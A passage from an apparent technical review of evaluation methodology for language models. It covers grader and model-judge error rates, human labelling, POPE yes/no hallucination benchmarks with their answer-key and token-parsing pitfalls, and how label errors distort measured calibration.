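Because some graders give scores between 0 and 1, Feng and colleagues generalise the two error rates. The strict error is how far correct answers score below 1 on average, and the lenient error is the average score of incorrect answers. For a grader that gives only 0 or 1, these are the false rejection rate *r* and the false acceptance rate *a*. The balanced error is the mean of the strict and lenient errors. AUROC measures how well a grader's score separates the answers that people called correct from the rest.

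| Grader | Strict error | Lenient error | Balanced error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.821 | 0.010 | 0.416 | 0.584 |
| Token F1 | 0.666 | 0.069 | 0.368 | 0.806 |
| Containment | 0.284 | 0.058 | 0.171 | 0.829 |
| BEM | 0.153 | 0.395 | 0.274 | 0.854 |
| PEDANTS | 0.164 | 0.318 | 0.241 | 0.850 |
| Model judge, five levels | 0.161 | 0.071 | 0.116 | 0.930 |
| Model judge, score from 0 to 1 | 0.169 | 0.062 | 0.116 | 0.921 |
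| Model judge, correct or incorrect | 0.198 | 0.027 | 0.112 | 0.894 |
| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.073 | 0.077 | 0.985 |

BEM and PEDANTS are small trained models that decide whether two answers are equivalent. They are the only graders in the table that are mainly too lenient. Containment does surprisingly well for a rule that needs no model, and its lenient error is lower than the five-level judge's.

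Exact match rejected 82% of the correct answers here, compared with 42% in the same group's pilot study. The pilot's prompt asked for "only a concise answer", while many EVOUNA answers are full sentences such as "The largest city in Ohio is Columbus." This probably explains most of the difference. A grader's error rate therefore depends on the answers it grades, and researchers can't apply it to a model that writes in another style.

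The winning grader, FactForm, is Feng and colleagues' own. A language model first writes Wikipedia searches from the question alone, so the answer can't influence the evidence, and condenses the results into a short factual note. The judge then records on a form whether the answer commits to one thing and whether that matches a reference. If there is no match, it records whether the note supports the answer. If the note doesn't address an answer unlike any reference, the judge uses its own knowledge. A program converts the form into a value, for instance 1 for a reference match or support from the note and 0 for a contradiction. A false statement about what the question asked cuts this value to a quarter. The value makes up 90% of the final score, and the judge's own estimate of whether the answer is correct makes up the other 10%.

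Feng and colleagues took precautions against favouring FactForm. They developed it on 624 other answers, froze it, fixed the conditions for success in advance and sealed all the scores before anyone labelled an answer. But they also chose the baselines and the criterion, and the criterion suits FactForm. The annotators judged whether answers were factually correct, whereas the three other model judges had instructions to rely only on the reference list. About 30% of the answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect are factually correct, so a judge that follows the references will mark some correct answers as wrong and score lower against factual labels.

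The results by group fit this explanation. On answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect, FactForm had a balanced error of 0.156, compared with 0.316 to 0.346 for the reference-based judges. On answers that EVOUNA marks correct, the correct-or-incorrect judge had a lower error than FactForm (0.192 compared with 0.244). Giving the other judges FactForm's note lowered their overall error to about 0.096 and closed roughly half the gap.

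FactForm's advantage also depends on the judging model. All the figures above use DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With GPT-6.1 Terra, on the 285 labelled answers that all four model-based graders scored, FactForm's balanced error was 0.071 and the others' were about 0.05, although the differences were within sampling error. The comparison is good evidence that independent facts help when references are incomplete, but weaker evidence for FactForm in particular, which costs about four times as much per answer as a reference-based judge.

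### How people label answers

All these comparisons use human labels as the standard, so it matters how people produce them. The main protection against bias is blinding. Kamalloo et al. labelled the answers themselves, but they hid which system had written each one and whether it was a reference answer. Feng et al. used unpaid colleagues and acquaintances as annotators. These annotators saw neither the references nor any grader's score, worked through the answers in different orders and were told not to use language models.

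Hiding the reference answer from annotators is suitable when they judge whether an answer is factually correct, but they have to see the reference when they judge whether an answer is equivalent to it, as they do for Santilli and colleagues' labels.

Usually, two people label every answer independently, and a third settles the disputes. In the study by Feng and colleagues, the two annotators disagreed on 44 of 400 answers. The adjudicator read both labels and the reasons for them, then sided with the stricter annotator 26 times, sided with the other 15 times, and chose a different label 3 times. After this review, 31 of the 44 answers counted as incorrect, which suggests that the annotators missed errors more often than they flagged ones that weren't there.

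The results depend on how 44 disputed labels are handled. FactForm's balanced error is 0.101 if every dispute goes to the stricter annotator, 0.085 if it goes to the other, and 0.061 if the disputed answers are left out. The error of the best reference-based judge changes similarly (0.126, 0.128 and 0.101). FactForm has the lower error in all three cases, so the ranking of the two graders is more reliable than either grader's exact error. Any study with adjudicated labels can run this check without collecting new labels.

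Some disputes between annotators have no right resolution. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, attribute part of the variation in human labels to ambiguous items and differing interpretations. Most of the 202 disputes that Kamalloo and colleagues found in 1,490 answers were of this kind. Annotators disagreed over questions with several valid answers and over questions like "latest series of keeping up with the kardashians", where the answer depends on the date. A majority vote on such a question produces a label but doesn't establish that the label is correct. Allowing annotators to mark an answer "undeterminable", as Feng and colleagues did, seems better than forcing a choice.

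### Errors that people miss on a first pass

Two annotators can also agree and both be wrong, especially on long answers. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers check chatbot replies to medical questions section by section. Of the 1,741 sections that contained a claim and had at least two annotators, everyone agreed on 77%, but everyone agreed that there was an error in only six.

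GPT-5 then checked the same text for errors and flagged 389 sections that were not already in dispute among the annotators. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers separately reviewed a pool of 834 sections, made up of these, the disputed sections and a few others. The table compares individual first-pass annotators and GPT-5 against labels that include each group's verdicts.

| | Share of errors found (experts) | Share of errors found (fact-checkers) | Share of flags that were right (experts) | Share of flags that were right (fact-checkers) |
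|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual annotator | 21% | 20% | 87% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 80% | 90% | 90% |

A typical annotator missed four errors in five. If Cecil and Freedman had kept only the sections where the first annotators agreed, just 2% of GPT-5's flags would have counted as right. GPT-5 would have looked useless as a judge because the annotators had missed the errors.

The true share could be even lower than 20%, because adjudicators saw only 35 sections that neither the annotators nor GPT-5 had flagged, all from replies to prompts meant to induce an error. Other features of the design tend to make the figure too low. Adjudicators read the comments from the annotators and GPT-5 before giving a final verdict, and a persuasive but mistaken comment could have swayed them. They also counted some faulty citations and missing information as errors, which the first annotators' instructions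 had largely excluded, so part of the gap comes from a change of criterion. GPT-5 also had an advantage because its flags helped to build the pool. New runs of GPT-5, and runs with Gemini, did less well but still found far more errors than an individual annotator.

Adjudication did not produce a reliable standard either. When two medical experts reviewed the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but nearly all their verdicts were "error", so chance alone would give almost as much agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, was only 0.05. Fact-checkers agreed with each other 67% of the time.

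Cecil and Freedman found the same pattern in MedExpert, an existing dataset of medical answers, most of which had one annotator. They reviewed sections that GPT-5 had flagged but that were treated as correct in the dataset, and experts confirmed an error in 78%. Some of these errors were outside the dataset's intended scope, such as a remark about stirrups during amniocentesis. Others could have caused harm, including a claim about how much bleeding is normal after the procedure.

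Short trivia answers are easier to grade because they usually make one claim, which the annotator looks up. Whole-answer labels on long text are more worrying. Among replies of one or two sections in which every section had a confirmed error, the most common rating for the whole reply was "fully accurate".

### What a model judge is shown

A model judge's label depends heavily on what its prompt contains besides the question and the answer. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) compared JEV, a cheap judge that returns only a verdict and probabilities, with GPT-6 and others. JEV came within three points of GPT-6 when the verdict could be read directly from the text, as when matching a final answer to a trusted reference. It fell 7 to 28 points behind on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles, where a judge must work out the answer itself. On long prose without any reference,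 every model judge tested performed close to chance but still reported high confidence.

A reference therefore makes an inexpensive judge usable, but any flaws in the reference carry over to the judge's labels. Feng and colleagues' development set included 26 answers that EVOUNA marked incorrect and people marked correct. Judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while judges given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. Across all 624 development answers, a reference-based judge wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66. Its acceptances are much more reliable than its rejections, so people who can review only some of the labels should start with the rejections. Experiments by Valjakka and colleagues showed that the wording of the criterion in the prompt matters at least as much as the reference.

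A model's verdict can even depend on the order of the material it is given. Kamalloo and colleagues found that InstructGPT, used as a judge, rejected two correct answers because the matching reference answer was in the middle of the list. It accepted both when that reference was moved to the top. The order of the answers has a similar effect when a judge has to choose the better of two. JEV changed its verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs when Li and colleagues swapped the two answers.

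### Repeated runs and missing verdicts

A judge can label the same answer differently on different runs. In the comparison by Feng and colleagues, two runs of the correct-or-incorrect judge differed by 0.018 on average, which for a 0/1 score means that about 18 labels in 1,000 flipped. This is much smaller than the judge's false rejection rate of 20%. Averaging repeated runs reduces random error but doesn't correct consistent errors, such as rejecting Columbus every time because the reference answer is Cleveland. Ielanskyi and colleagues note that labels also change with the prompt and the model family, so they average over several different judges.

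Some judges may also decline to give a verdict. In an audit of four earlier graders, Feng and colleagues found that 79% to 89% of the answers marked "cannot judge" were correct, presumably because such a judge can't confirm a correct answer that is missing from the references. GPT-6.1 Terra declined to judge 8% to 13% of answers under the prompts for the reference-based judges.

How a study handles missing verdicts can change its accuracy figure. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge declines to grade 10, of which 8 are correct, but grades the rest correctly. Leaving out the 10 gives an accuracy of 62 out of 90, or 69%. Counting them all as incorrect gives 62%, and counting them all as correct gives 72%. A cautious study reports both of these extremes.

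### When a judge grades its own family

Researchers often suspect that a model judge favours answers from its own family, and Feng and colleagues list self-preference among the known biases of such judges. The data from Kamalloo and colleagues include a direct case, because InstructGPT judged its own answers:

| InstructGPT's answers | Accuracy, InstructGPT as judge | Accuracy, people |
|---|---|---|
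| No examples in the prompt | 77.1% | 71.4% |
| 64 examples in the prompt | 67.8% | 75.8% |

The same model wrote both sets of answers, but the judge overrated one and underrated the other, so simple favouritism can't explain the difference. The answers written without examples were long and detailed, and 47 of them contained claims the annotators could not trace to any source. The judge accepted 30 of these, while GPT-4, from the same company, accepted only 9. Answer length and judging ability seem to explain more here than model family does, though one old model is weak evidence about current ones.

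Santilli and colleagues warn that if the judge also helps to produce the confidence score under test, the two may make the same mistakes, which would make the confidence method look better than it is. They expect the effect to be limited because judges err fairly rarely. A study can avoid the problem by using a judge from another model family, as Feng and colleagues did in their main comparison, where DeepSeek judged answers from other developers' systems. If that isn't possible, comparing *r* and *a* across answering models will show whether the judge grades models from its own family differently.

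### Drawing and weighting a validation sample

Error rates change with the style of the answers, the quality of the references and the judge, so each study needs its own validation sample, a set of answers that people label under the intended criterion. The sample should come from the answers that the study scores, and the prompt and cut-off should be final before labelling starts. If researchers test a grader on answers they used to tune it, they will overestimate its accuracy. Feng and colleagues even removed new questions that were worded much like any they had used in development.

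A purely random sample is valid but can be inefficient, because it may contain few wrong answers. In their pilot, exact match accepted none of the 26 wrong answers, but with so few cases the actual false acceptance rate could still be as high as about 11% (at 95% confidence). Sampling separately from the answers the grader accepts and those it rejects helps to get enough of both. Feng and colleagues divided their answers into 20 groups by dataset, answering system and EVOUNA label, and took about 50 from each.

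It also pays to label more of the answers on which graders disagree, since at least one grader must be wrong there. Each labelled answer then needs a weight equal to 1 divided by its chance of selection. If *w* is that weight, the false rejection rate is

$$\hat r=\frac{\text{sum of } w \text{ over correct answers that the grader rejected}}{\text{sum of } w \text{ over all correct answers}}$$

and the false acceptance rate has the same form, with wrong answers in place of correct ones. Suppose two graders disagree on 200 of 1,000 answers. People label all 200, plus a random 200 of the other 800, so each answer in the second group stands for four.

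| Group | Answers | Labelled | Weight | Correct among labelled | Wrongly rejected by the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graders disagree | 200 | 200 | 1 | 120 | 60 |
| Graders agree | 800 | 200 | 4 | 140 | 3 |

Without weights, the false rejection rate appears to be 63/260, or 24%. With weights, it is (60 + 4 × 3)/(120 + 4 × 140) = 72/680, or 11%.

Weighting makes just as large a difference in real data. Feng and colleagues labelled all 167 answers on which FactForm disagreed with a reference-based judge and a random 233 of the other 831. FactForm's balanced error is 0.077 when the labels are weighted to correct for this uneven sampling and 0.146 when they are not. Of the answers people reached a decision on, they marked 71% correct, but the weighted estimate for the full set is about 64%.

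Published agreement figures sometimes come from samples without such weights. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared two graders with human labels on 200 answers, chosen to include many cases where the graders disagreed. Agreement with people was 0.72 for a GPT-4o-mini judge and 0.14 for ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L flagged as hallucinations were hallucinations, compared with 74% for the judge. These results show which grader to trust when the two disagree, but they don't measure how often either grader is wrong on ordinary answers.

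The random share from the answers both graders agreed on should not be skipped. In the worked example, it pointed to an estimated 12 false rejections that both graders made, all of which a sample of disputes alone would have missed. Shared errors are a risk with model judges. Li and colleagues cite a comparison in which three other cheap judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident mistakes.

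Selecting answers by the judge's confidence has a mixed record. It worked fairly well with JEV, which was right on 94.7% of the items where its confidence was at least 0.9, about as often as GPT-6. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, found the opposite with a different task and judge. A GPT-5.6 model had to predict the rolls of loaded dice from written descriptions. It reported a confidence of 91 out of 100 when the description was uninformative and its prediction was badly wrong, but only 15 when the description was precise and its prediction was almost exactly right. Sending the cases with the lowest confidence to experts did no better than choosing cases at random.

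Lail also tested selection rules on sentence pairs that 100 people had labelled. Part of the judge's uncertainty about these pairs reflects real disagreement between people, and more labels can't remove that part. A rule designed to target only the remaining uncertainty removed 83% more error than ranking by total uncertainty, but choosing the items with the fewest existing labels did about as well. Such rules help to decide where extra labels will improve a dataset. A sample chosen this way can still be used to estimate *r* and *a*, provided every answer had a known, non-zero chance of selection.

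Grading short answers by hand takes a modest amount of work. In the study by Feng and colleagues, the two annotators reported spending 670 and 415 minutes on 400 answers, about 18 hours in total before adjudication.

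## Using yes/no questions to get the label

Researchers can avoid most of this grading work by asking yes/no questions. They fix the right answer before the model replies, so they can grade the reply by checking it against an answer key. Nobody has to decide whether a paraphrase matches a reference or whether an extra detail is true. Similarly, studies of probes use true/false statements as training data, and some calibration studies use multiple-choice questions.

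The best-known example is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), a test for vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and reply in text. Li, Du and colleagues designed it in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) because free descriptions of images were hard to grade. The usual metric, CHAIR, searches a caption for object names and checks each one against the objects that people marked in the image. CHAIR_I is the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image, and CHAIR_S is the share of captions that mention at least one absent object.

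Searching captions for object words leads to mistakes. *THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a caption with "toilet seat", which CHAIR counts as a chair because "seat" is on its list of synonyms for "chair". The result also depends on the prompt. When Li, Du and colleagues asked the model LLaVA for a "short caption", 10.5% of the objects it mentioned were absent from the image, compared with 18.8% when they asked for a "brief description".

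POPE instead asks "Is there a car in the image?", or the same about another object. The standard version has 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection in which people marked 80 kinds of object. Each photograph gets three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. POPE has three splits, which differ only in how they choose the absent objects:

- The random split picks any absent objects.
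- The popular split picks the absent objects that are most common in the whole dataset.
- The adversarial split picks the absent objects that most often appear alongside the ones in the photograph, such as skis in a snowboarding scene.

Each split therefore has 1,500 questions with the answer "yes" and 1,500 with the answer "no". The choice of absent objects has a large effect on accuracy. The model InstructBLIP scored 89% on the random split, 81% on the popular split and 74% on the adversarial split, although the "yes" questions were the same in all three.

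### A model that always answers yes

POPE's main metric is F1, here computed from answers instead of words. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right, recall is the share of present objects that get a "yes", and F1 combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

*TP* (true positives) counts present objects that got a "yes", *FP* (false positives) counts absent objects that got a "yes", and *FN* (false negatives) counts present objects that got a "no".

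A model that ignores the image and always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.667. A model that always answers "no" is right just as often, but its F1 is 0. Tossing a coin gives about 0.5. An F1 of 0.67 can therefore look like mediocre performance when the model has shown no ability at all. Several of the first models that Li, Du and colleagues tested were in this position on the adversarial split:

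| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100.0% | 66.7% | 100.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 50.7% | 50.3% | 99.3% | 66.8% | 98.7% |
| LLaVA | 50.8% | 50.4% | 99.9% | 67.0% | 99.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 66.6% | 62.5% | 83.3% | 71.4% | 66.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 74.4% | 67.7% | 93.3% | 78.5% | 69.0% |

MiniGPT-4 beats LLaVA by 16 points of accuracy but only 4 points of F1. The yes-rate, the share of questions that a model answers with "yes", explains why these gaps differ. On a balanced set, it equals recall divided by twice the precision, so readers can calculate it from those two numbers but not from F1 alone.

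The always-yes baseline also weakens the argument that POPE is less sensitive to prompt wording than CHAIR. Li, Du and colleagues reworded the POPE question in four ways and found that LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7%, while its CHAIR_I ranged from 10.5% to 18.8% across four caption prompts. But LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions in the main test, and F1 can hardly change for such a model, whatever the wording. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that POPE is stable for a model whose answers depend on the image.

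Precision and F1 also depend on POPE's even split between questions about present and absent objects, which is artificial because most photographs contain only a few of the 80 objects. When Kaul and colleagues asked models about all 80 objects in each of 5,000 images, LLaVA-v1.3's F1 fell from 73.0% on POPE to 14.3%, and its precision fell from 58.0% to 7.7%. They conclude that POPE severely underestimates hallucination, but much of the drop follows from the new mix of questions. The model's precision and recall on POPE imply that it answered "yes" for about 71% of absent objects. In an image with 4 of the 80 objects, that rate would produce about 54 false "yes" answers and 4 true ones, for a precision of 7%. The share of absent objects that get a "yes" doesn't depend on the split, so it is easier to compare across tests, as long as the tests choose absent objects in the same way.

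### Errors in the answer key

POPE takes its labels from the MSCOCO annotations, so its scores are only as reliable as those annotations. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) checked the labels by relabelling all 500 images. Two people agreed on a label of "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question.

| POPE's answer | Split | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | all (same questions) | 9.3% | 13.8% |
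| No | random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| No | popular | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| No | adversarial | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| No | average | 1.7% | 4.3% |

When the original annotators wrongly labeled an object "yes", they had often confused similar things, such as by marking a scooter as a motorcycle or parsley as broccoli. When they wrongly answered "no", they had missed objects that were hard to see, such as a person behind glass or a strip of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

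Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and scored 17 models with the original and revised answer keys. Averaged over the splits, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, while InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. Only 1.4 points of F1 had separated first place from twelfth in the original scores, so modest changes could reorder the models. The changes in rank were also related to how often a model had answered "yes" to the original questions. All five models that had done so more than half the time fell, by 6 to 10 places, and all six that had done so less than 45% of the time rose, by 3 to 10 places.

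The errors in the original key favoured models that answered "yes" too readily, a clear case of correlated label error. A model that accepted the scooter as a motorcycle got a true positive, and a model that correctly rejected it got a false negative. InternVL2.5-78B averaged 254 false negatives per split under the original key and 78 under the corrected one. On the random split, the corrections nearly doubled the false positives of most models, because "yes" answers that had counted as correct now counted as hallucinations.

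The new key has a different balance of "yes" and "no" answers, so scores under the two keys are hard to compare directly. On the adversarial split, 1,187 "yes" and 1,497 "no" questions remain, so a model that always answers "yes" now gets an F1 of 0.613.

Relabelling also requires deciding what the words mean, even when the answer is only yes or no. An earlier revision of the labels, in *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2024), raised GPT-4o's F1 on the random split from 84.5% to 89.5%. One of its corrections was to a computer monitor labelled as a TV, but Kaul and colleagues note that MSCOCO's TV category includes computer monitors, so the original label was right by the dataset's own definition. A model given only the question has no access to that definition, and most people would probably agree with the correction.

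Changing the source of the answer key can change scores as much as correcting errors in the key. Li, Du and colleagues built another version of POPE from the output of SEEM, a program that finds and outlines objects automatically. MiniGPT-4's F1 on the adversarial split was 62.7% in this version and 71.4% in the version built from human annotations. The three models they tested ranked in the same order in both versions.

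### Misreading the model's answer

A program must also read the answer correctly. The simplest method searches the model's reply for "yes" or "no", but some replies contain neither. *ReCo* (2025) reports that MiniGPT4 fails to give a proper yes or no to most such questions, and that small changes to the evaluation script can therefore greatly change its accuracy and F1. Suppose a model correctly answers half of a balanced set of questions and gives unreadable replies to the rest. Its F1 is 0.80 if the script counts unreadable replies as "yes", 0.67 if it counts them as "no", and 1.00 if it leaves them out.

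Other scripts compare logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token, instead of reading the text. They pick "yes" or "no" according to which scores higher. The comparison is complicated because a model's vocabulary has several tokens for each word, with and without a capital letter and with and without a space in front.

Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, discovered how much this matters when they tried to reproduce a published baseline for LLaVA-1.5-7B and got a higher score. They then compared two rules on all 9,000 POPE questions. One rule looks only at the tokens for lower-case "yes" and "no" without a space (numbers 3582 and 1217 in the vocabulary). The model never produced either of them. At that point in the prompt it always produced a capitalised "Yes" or "No" with a space in front. The other rule compares the highest score among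 four forms of "yes" with the highest among four forms of "no", which recovers what the model actually answered. On the adversarial split the results were as follows:

| | Eight tokens (actual answers) | Two tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Present, read as "yes" | 1,174 | 1,438 |
| Present, read as "no" | 326 | 62 |
| Absent, read as "yes" | 182 | 842 |
| Absent, read as "no" | 1,318 | 658 |
| Precision | 0.866 | 0.631 |
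| Recall | 0.783 | 0.959 |
| Yes-rate | 45% | 76% |
| F1 | 0.8221 | 0.7608 |

The two-token rule never changed a "Yes", but it turned 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers into "yes". Of these, 660 were about absent objects and became false positives. The other 264 were about present objects that the model had missed, and they became true positives. The F1 scores follow from these counts:

$$\frac{2\times1174}{2\times1174+182+326}=0.8221\qquad\frac{2\times1438}{2\times1438+842+62}=0.7608$$

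F1 understates the damage because the 264 accidental hits partly offset the 660 new errors. Accuracy fell from 83% to 70%, and the share of absent objects that the model appeared to hallucinate rose from 12% to 56%, although its answers had not changed. F1 differed less on the other splits, by 5.4 points on the popular split and 3.2 on the random split.

Jayakumar and Thilak repeated the audit with four more models. They applied LLaVA-1.5's token numbers to each one, then tried a rule that finds the right tokens in the model's own vocabulary, and finally searched the text of the reply. These are the F1 scores on the adversarial split:

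| Model | LLaVA-1.5's two tokens | LLaVA-1.5's eight tokens | Model's own tokens | Text search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.761 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.852 | 0.852 |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 0.707 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.667 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-LLaMA2-7B | 0.775 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.846 | 0.846 |

The eight tokens that worked for LLaVA-1.5 gave an F1 of zero for the two models with unrelated vocabularies. The two-token rule put those models at or almost at the always-yes baseline, which is more dangerous than a score of zero because it could be mistaken for a real result. The two-token rule also ranked mPLUG-Owl2 as the best of the five models and LLaVA-1.6-Mistral as the worst, when mPLUG-Owl2 is actually the worst and LLaVA-1.6-Mistral the best. Searching the text failed for InstructBLIP because the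 decoded text didn't begin with the answer, so the search picked up a "yes" or "no" from the wrong place.

Jayakumar and Thilak's audit looked at six papers on reducing hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Five report adversarial gains smaller than the 6.1 points that came from the choice of tokens alone, and the papers' baselines for the same model range from 73.5% to 82.1%. This doesn't show that any published result is wrong, because none of the six states how it read the answers, and any of them may have used a sound method. The audit also ran a compressed, 4-bit version of the model, so its 82.2% shouldn't replace any paper's baseline. A gain is still informative if the paper measured the baseline and the new method the same way. Researchers could resolve this uncertainty by publishing the generated token for every question, which takes almost no effort to record.

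### Rejecting a false statement and not producing one

Even when the answer key is correct and the model's reply is read correctly, a model that denies seeing a clock may still mention one in its description. Li, Du and colleagues checked this for two models and found close agreement between answers and captions. InstructBLIP answered "no" about 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions, while MiniGPT-4 answered "no" about 1,445 and mentioned five. MiniGPT-4 also mentioned 1,034 objects in captions and later confirmed 961 of them. The agreement on "no" answers is weaker evidence than it seems, because a caption names only a few objects and would leave out most absent ones anyway.

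A more demanding test looks only at objects that a model has invented. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 images, then asked it about every absent object it had mentioned. In one case, it had described a clock on the wall but correctly answered "no" when asked whether there was a clock. Removing the objects that the model denied cut CHAIR_I from 14.3% to 9.3%. If *d* is the number of denied objects as a share of all mentions, then

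$$\frac{0.143-d}{1-d}=0.093$$

and *d* is about 0.055, or 39% of the invented objects. The model confirmed the other 61%. A yes/no test would thus have caught most of these hallucinations but missed about two in five. Chen and colleagues take the result as evidence that models verify better than they generate, but they asked only about absent objects. A model that always answered "no" would have looked perfect.

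Yes/no questions and open-ended descriptions can also rank models differently. Kaul and colleagues had 11 models describe images in detail, then used small language models to identify which of 80 objects each description implied were present. They kept a verdict only if all nine combinations of three models and three question wordings agreed. The rank correlation between these scores and POPE was 0.2, rising to 0.4 when the yes/no test covered all 80 objects. With only 11 models, a correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true value anywhere from moderately negative to fairly strongly positive. The description score also rises when a model mentions more of the objects present, so it doesn't measure hallucination alone. Still, some reversals were large. LLaVA-v1.5 scored higher than LLaVA-v1.3 on POPE, with an F1 of 86.1% against 73.0%, but its precision on descriptions was 10 points lower.

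Newer models still invent objects in free descriptions. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a CHAIR_I of 14.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 11.7% for Dream-VL, the best model tested. By contrast, Neuhaus and Hein found that many models answer more than 90% of both the "yes" and the "no" questions correctly on POPE. A low error rate on one measure can't substitute for a low error rate on the other, because CHAIR_I divides by the number of objects a model mentions, while POPE divides by the number a researcher asks about.

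A yes/no score may not carry over to other kinds of questions about images. In *To See or To Please* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B led nine models on a mixture of four task types but scored below the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B on POPE, a yes/no benchmark. Its accuracy dropped from 91.5% on the random split to 81.5% on the adversarial one. Each split had only 200 questions, so small differences between models on this test are not reliable.

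The difference between the two formats also appears without images. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) tested GPT 5.4 on the scores of basketball games from around 2013. The model produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Guessing explains only part of this gap. To average 84% on the yes/no questions, the model would have to answer 68% of them correctly without guessing and guess at random on the rest, and 68% is still well above the 50% of scores it produced.

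A model that accepts the right answer may also accept a wrong one. If GPT 5.4's answers about true and false statements are independent, it accepts only the right score in 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88), both scores in 10%, neither in 18% and only the wrong one in 2%. The model would get 80% in a study that asks only about true statements, but 70% in one that requires it to accept the true score and reject the false one.

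Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, to see how this gap arises. The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it, and further training on unrelated facts damaged production more than verification. But when the researchers replaced the answer to a fact with a new one, the models produced only the new answer while still accepting both, so the yes/no questions exposed an error that the free answers didn't contain.

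Well-known models showed a weaker form of the same problem with weekly music charts. They were less likely to reject a song that had held the rank in a neighbouring week than to reject a random song from the top ten. As with POPE's adversarial split, the measured error depends on which false statements the researcher picks.

The yes/no format can remove a model's option to abstain. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the family, refused most requests to produce facts from the less well-covered datasets, where it was almost never right. It refused less often when Davidson and colleagues asked it to verify those facts.

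## How the label changes measured calibration

Calibration compares a model's confidence with its accuracy, and measured accuracy depends on the grader. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. In the pilot study by Feng and colleagues, exact match rejected 42% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. With those error rates, the model's measured accuracy would be 0.58 × 80% = 46.4%. The model would appear overconfident by 33.6 percentage points, and its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.336.

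The same grader can also hide miscalibration. A model with 50% stated confidence and 86% accuracy is badly underconfident, but its accuracy under the grader is 49.9%, so the measured ECE falls from 0.36 to almost zero. False acceptances hide overconfidence instead. A model with 90% stated confidence and 70% accuracy looks calibrated if the grader passes two-thirds of its wrong answers.

Most models vary their confidence from answer to answer. If the model is perfectly calibrated and the grader's error rates are the same at every level of confidence *p*, then

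apparent overconfidence at *p* = *rp* − *a*(1 − *p*).

The table applies this to a perfectly calibrated model and three graders. The first two graders have the error rates that exact match and containment had in the pilot. The third has roughly the error rates of BEM, the lenient trained grader in the same group's later comparison.

| Confidence and true accuracy | Measured, exact match (*r* = 0.42, *a* = 0) | Measured, containment (*r* = 0.17, *a* = 0.08) | Measured, lenient grader (*r* = 0.15, *a* = 0.40) |
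|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 55% | 79% | 83% |
| 80% | 46% | 68% | 76% |
| 50% | 29% | 46% | 63% |
| 20% | 12% | 23% | 49% |

Exact match distorts measured calibration most at the top of the confidence range, where the model appears overconfident by 40 points, compared with 8 points at the bottom. A researcher could easily conclude that the model is least reliable when it is most sure. With the lenient grader, the model looks overconfident above 73% confidence and underconfident below it, as if its confidence were too extreme in both directions.

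### How one wrong label shifts a comparison

Researchers often measure calibration to choose between ways of assigning confidence to a model's answers. They might use the model's stated confidence unchanged, give every answer the same confidence, or use labelled answers to fit a correction. Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve from the original score to the probability of being correct, while isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Researchers usually keep the method with the lowest Brier score.

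Feng and colleagues derive exactly how label errors affect this choice. Let *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* be the confidences that two rules give to answer *i*, let *yᵢ* be the true label and let *sᵢ* be the grader's label. Under the grader's labels, the difference between the two Brier scores is

$$D_s=\frac1n\sum_i\left[(p_i-s_i)^2-(q_i-s_i)^2\right]=\frac1n\sum_i\left[p_i^2-q_i^2-2s_i(p_i-q_i)\right]$$

The difference under the true labels, *D_y*, has the same form with *yᵢ* in place of *sᵢ*. Subtracting one from the other cancels the squares:

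$$D_s-D_y=-\frac2n\sum_i (p_i-q_i)(s_i-y_i)$$

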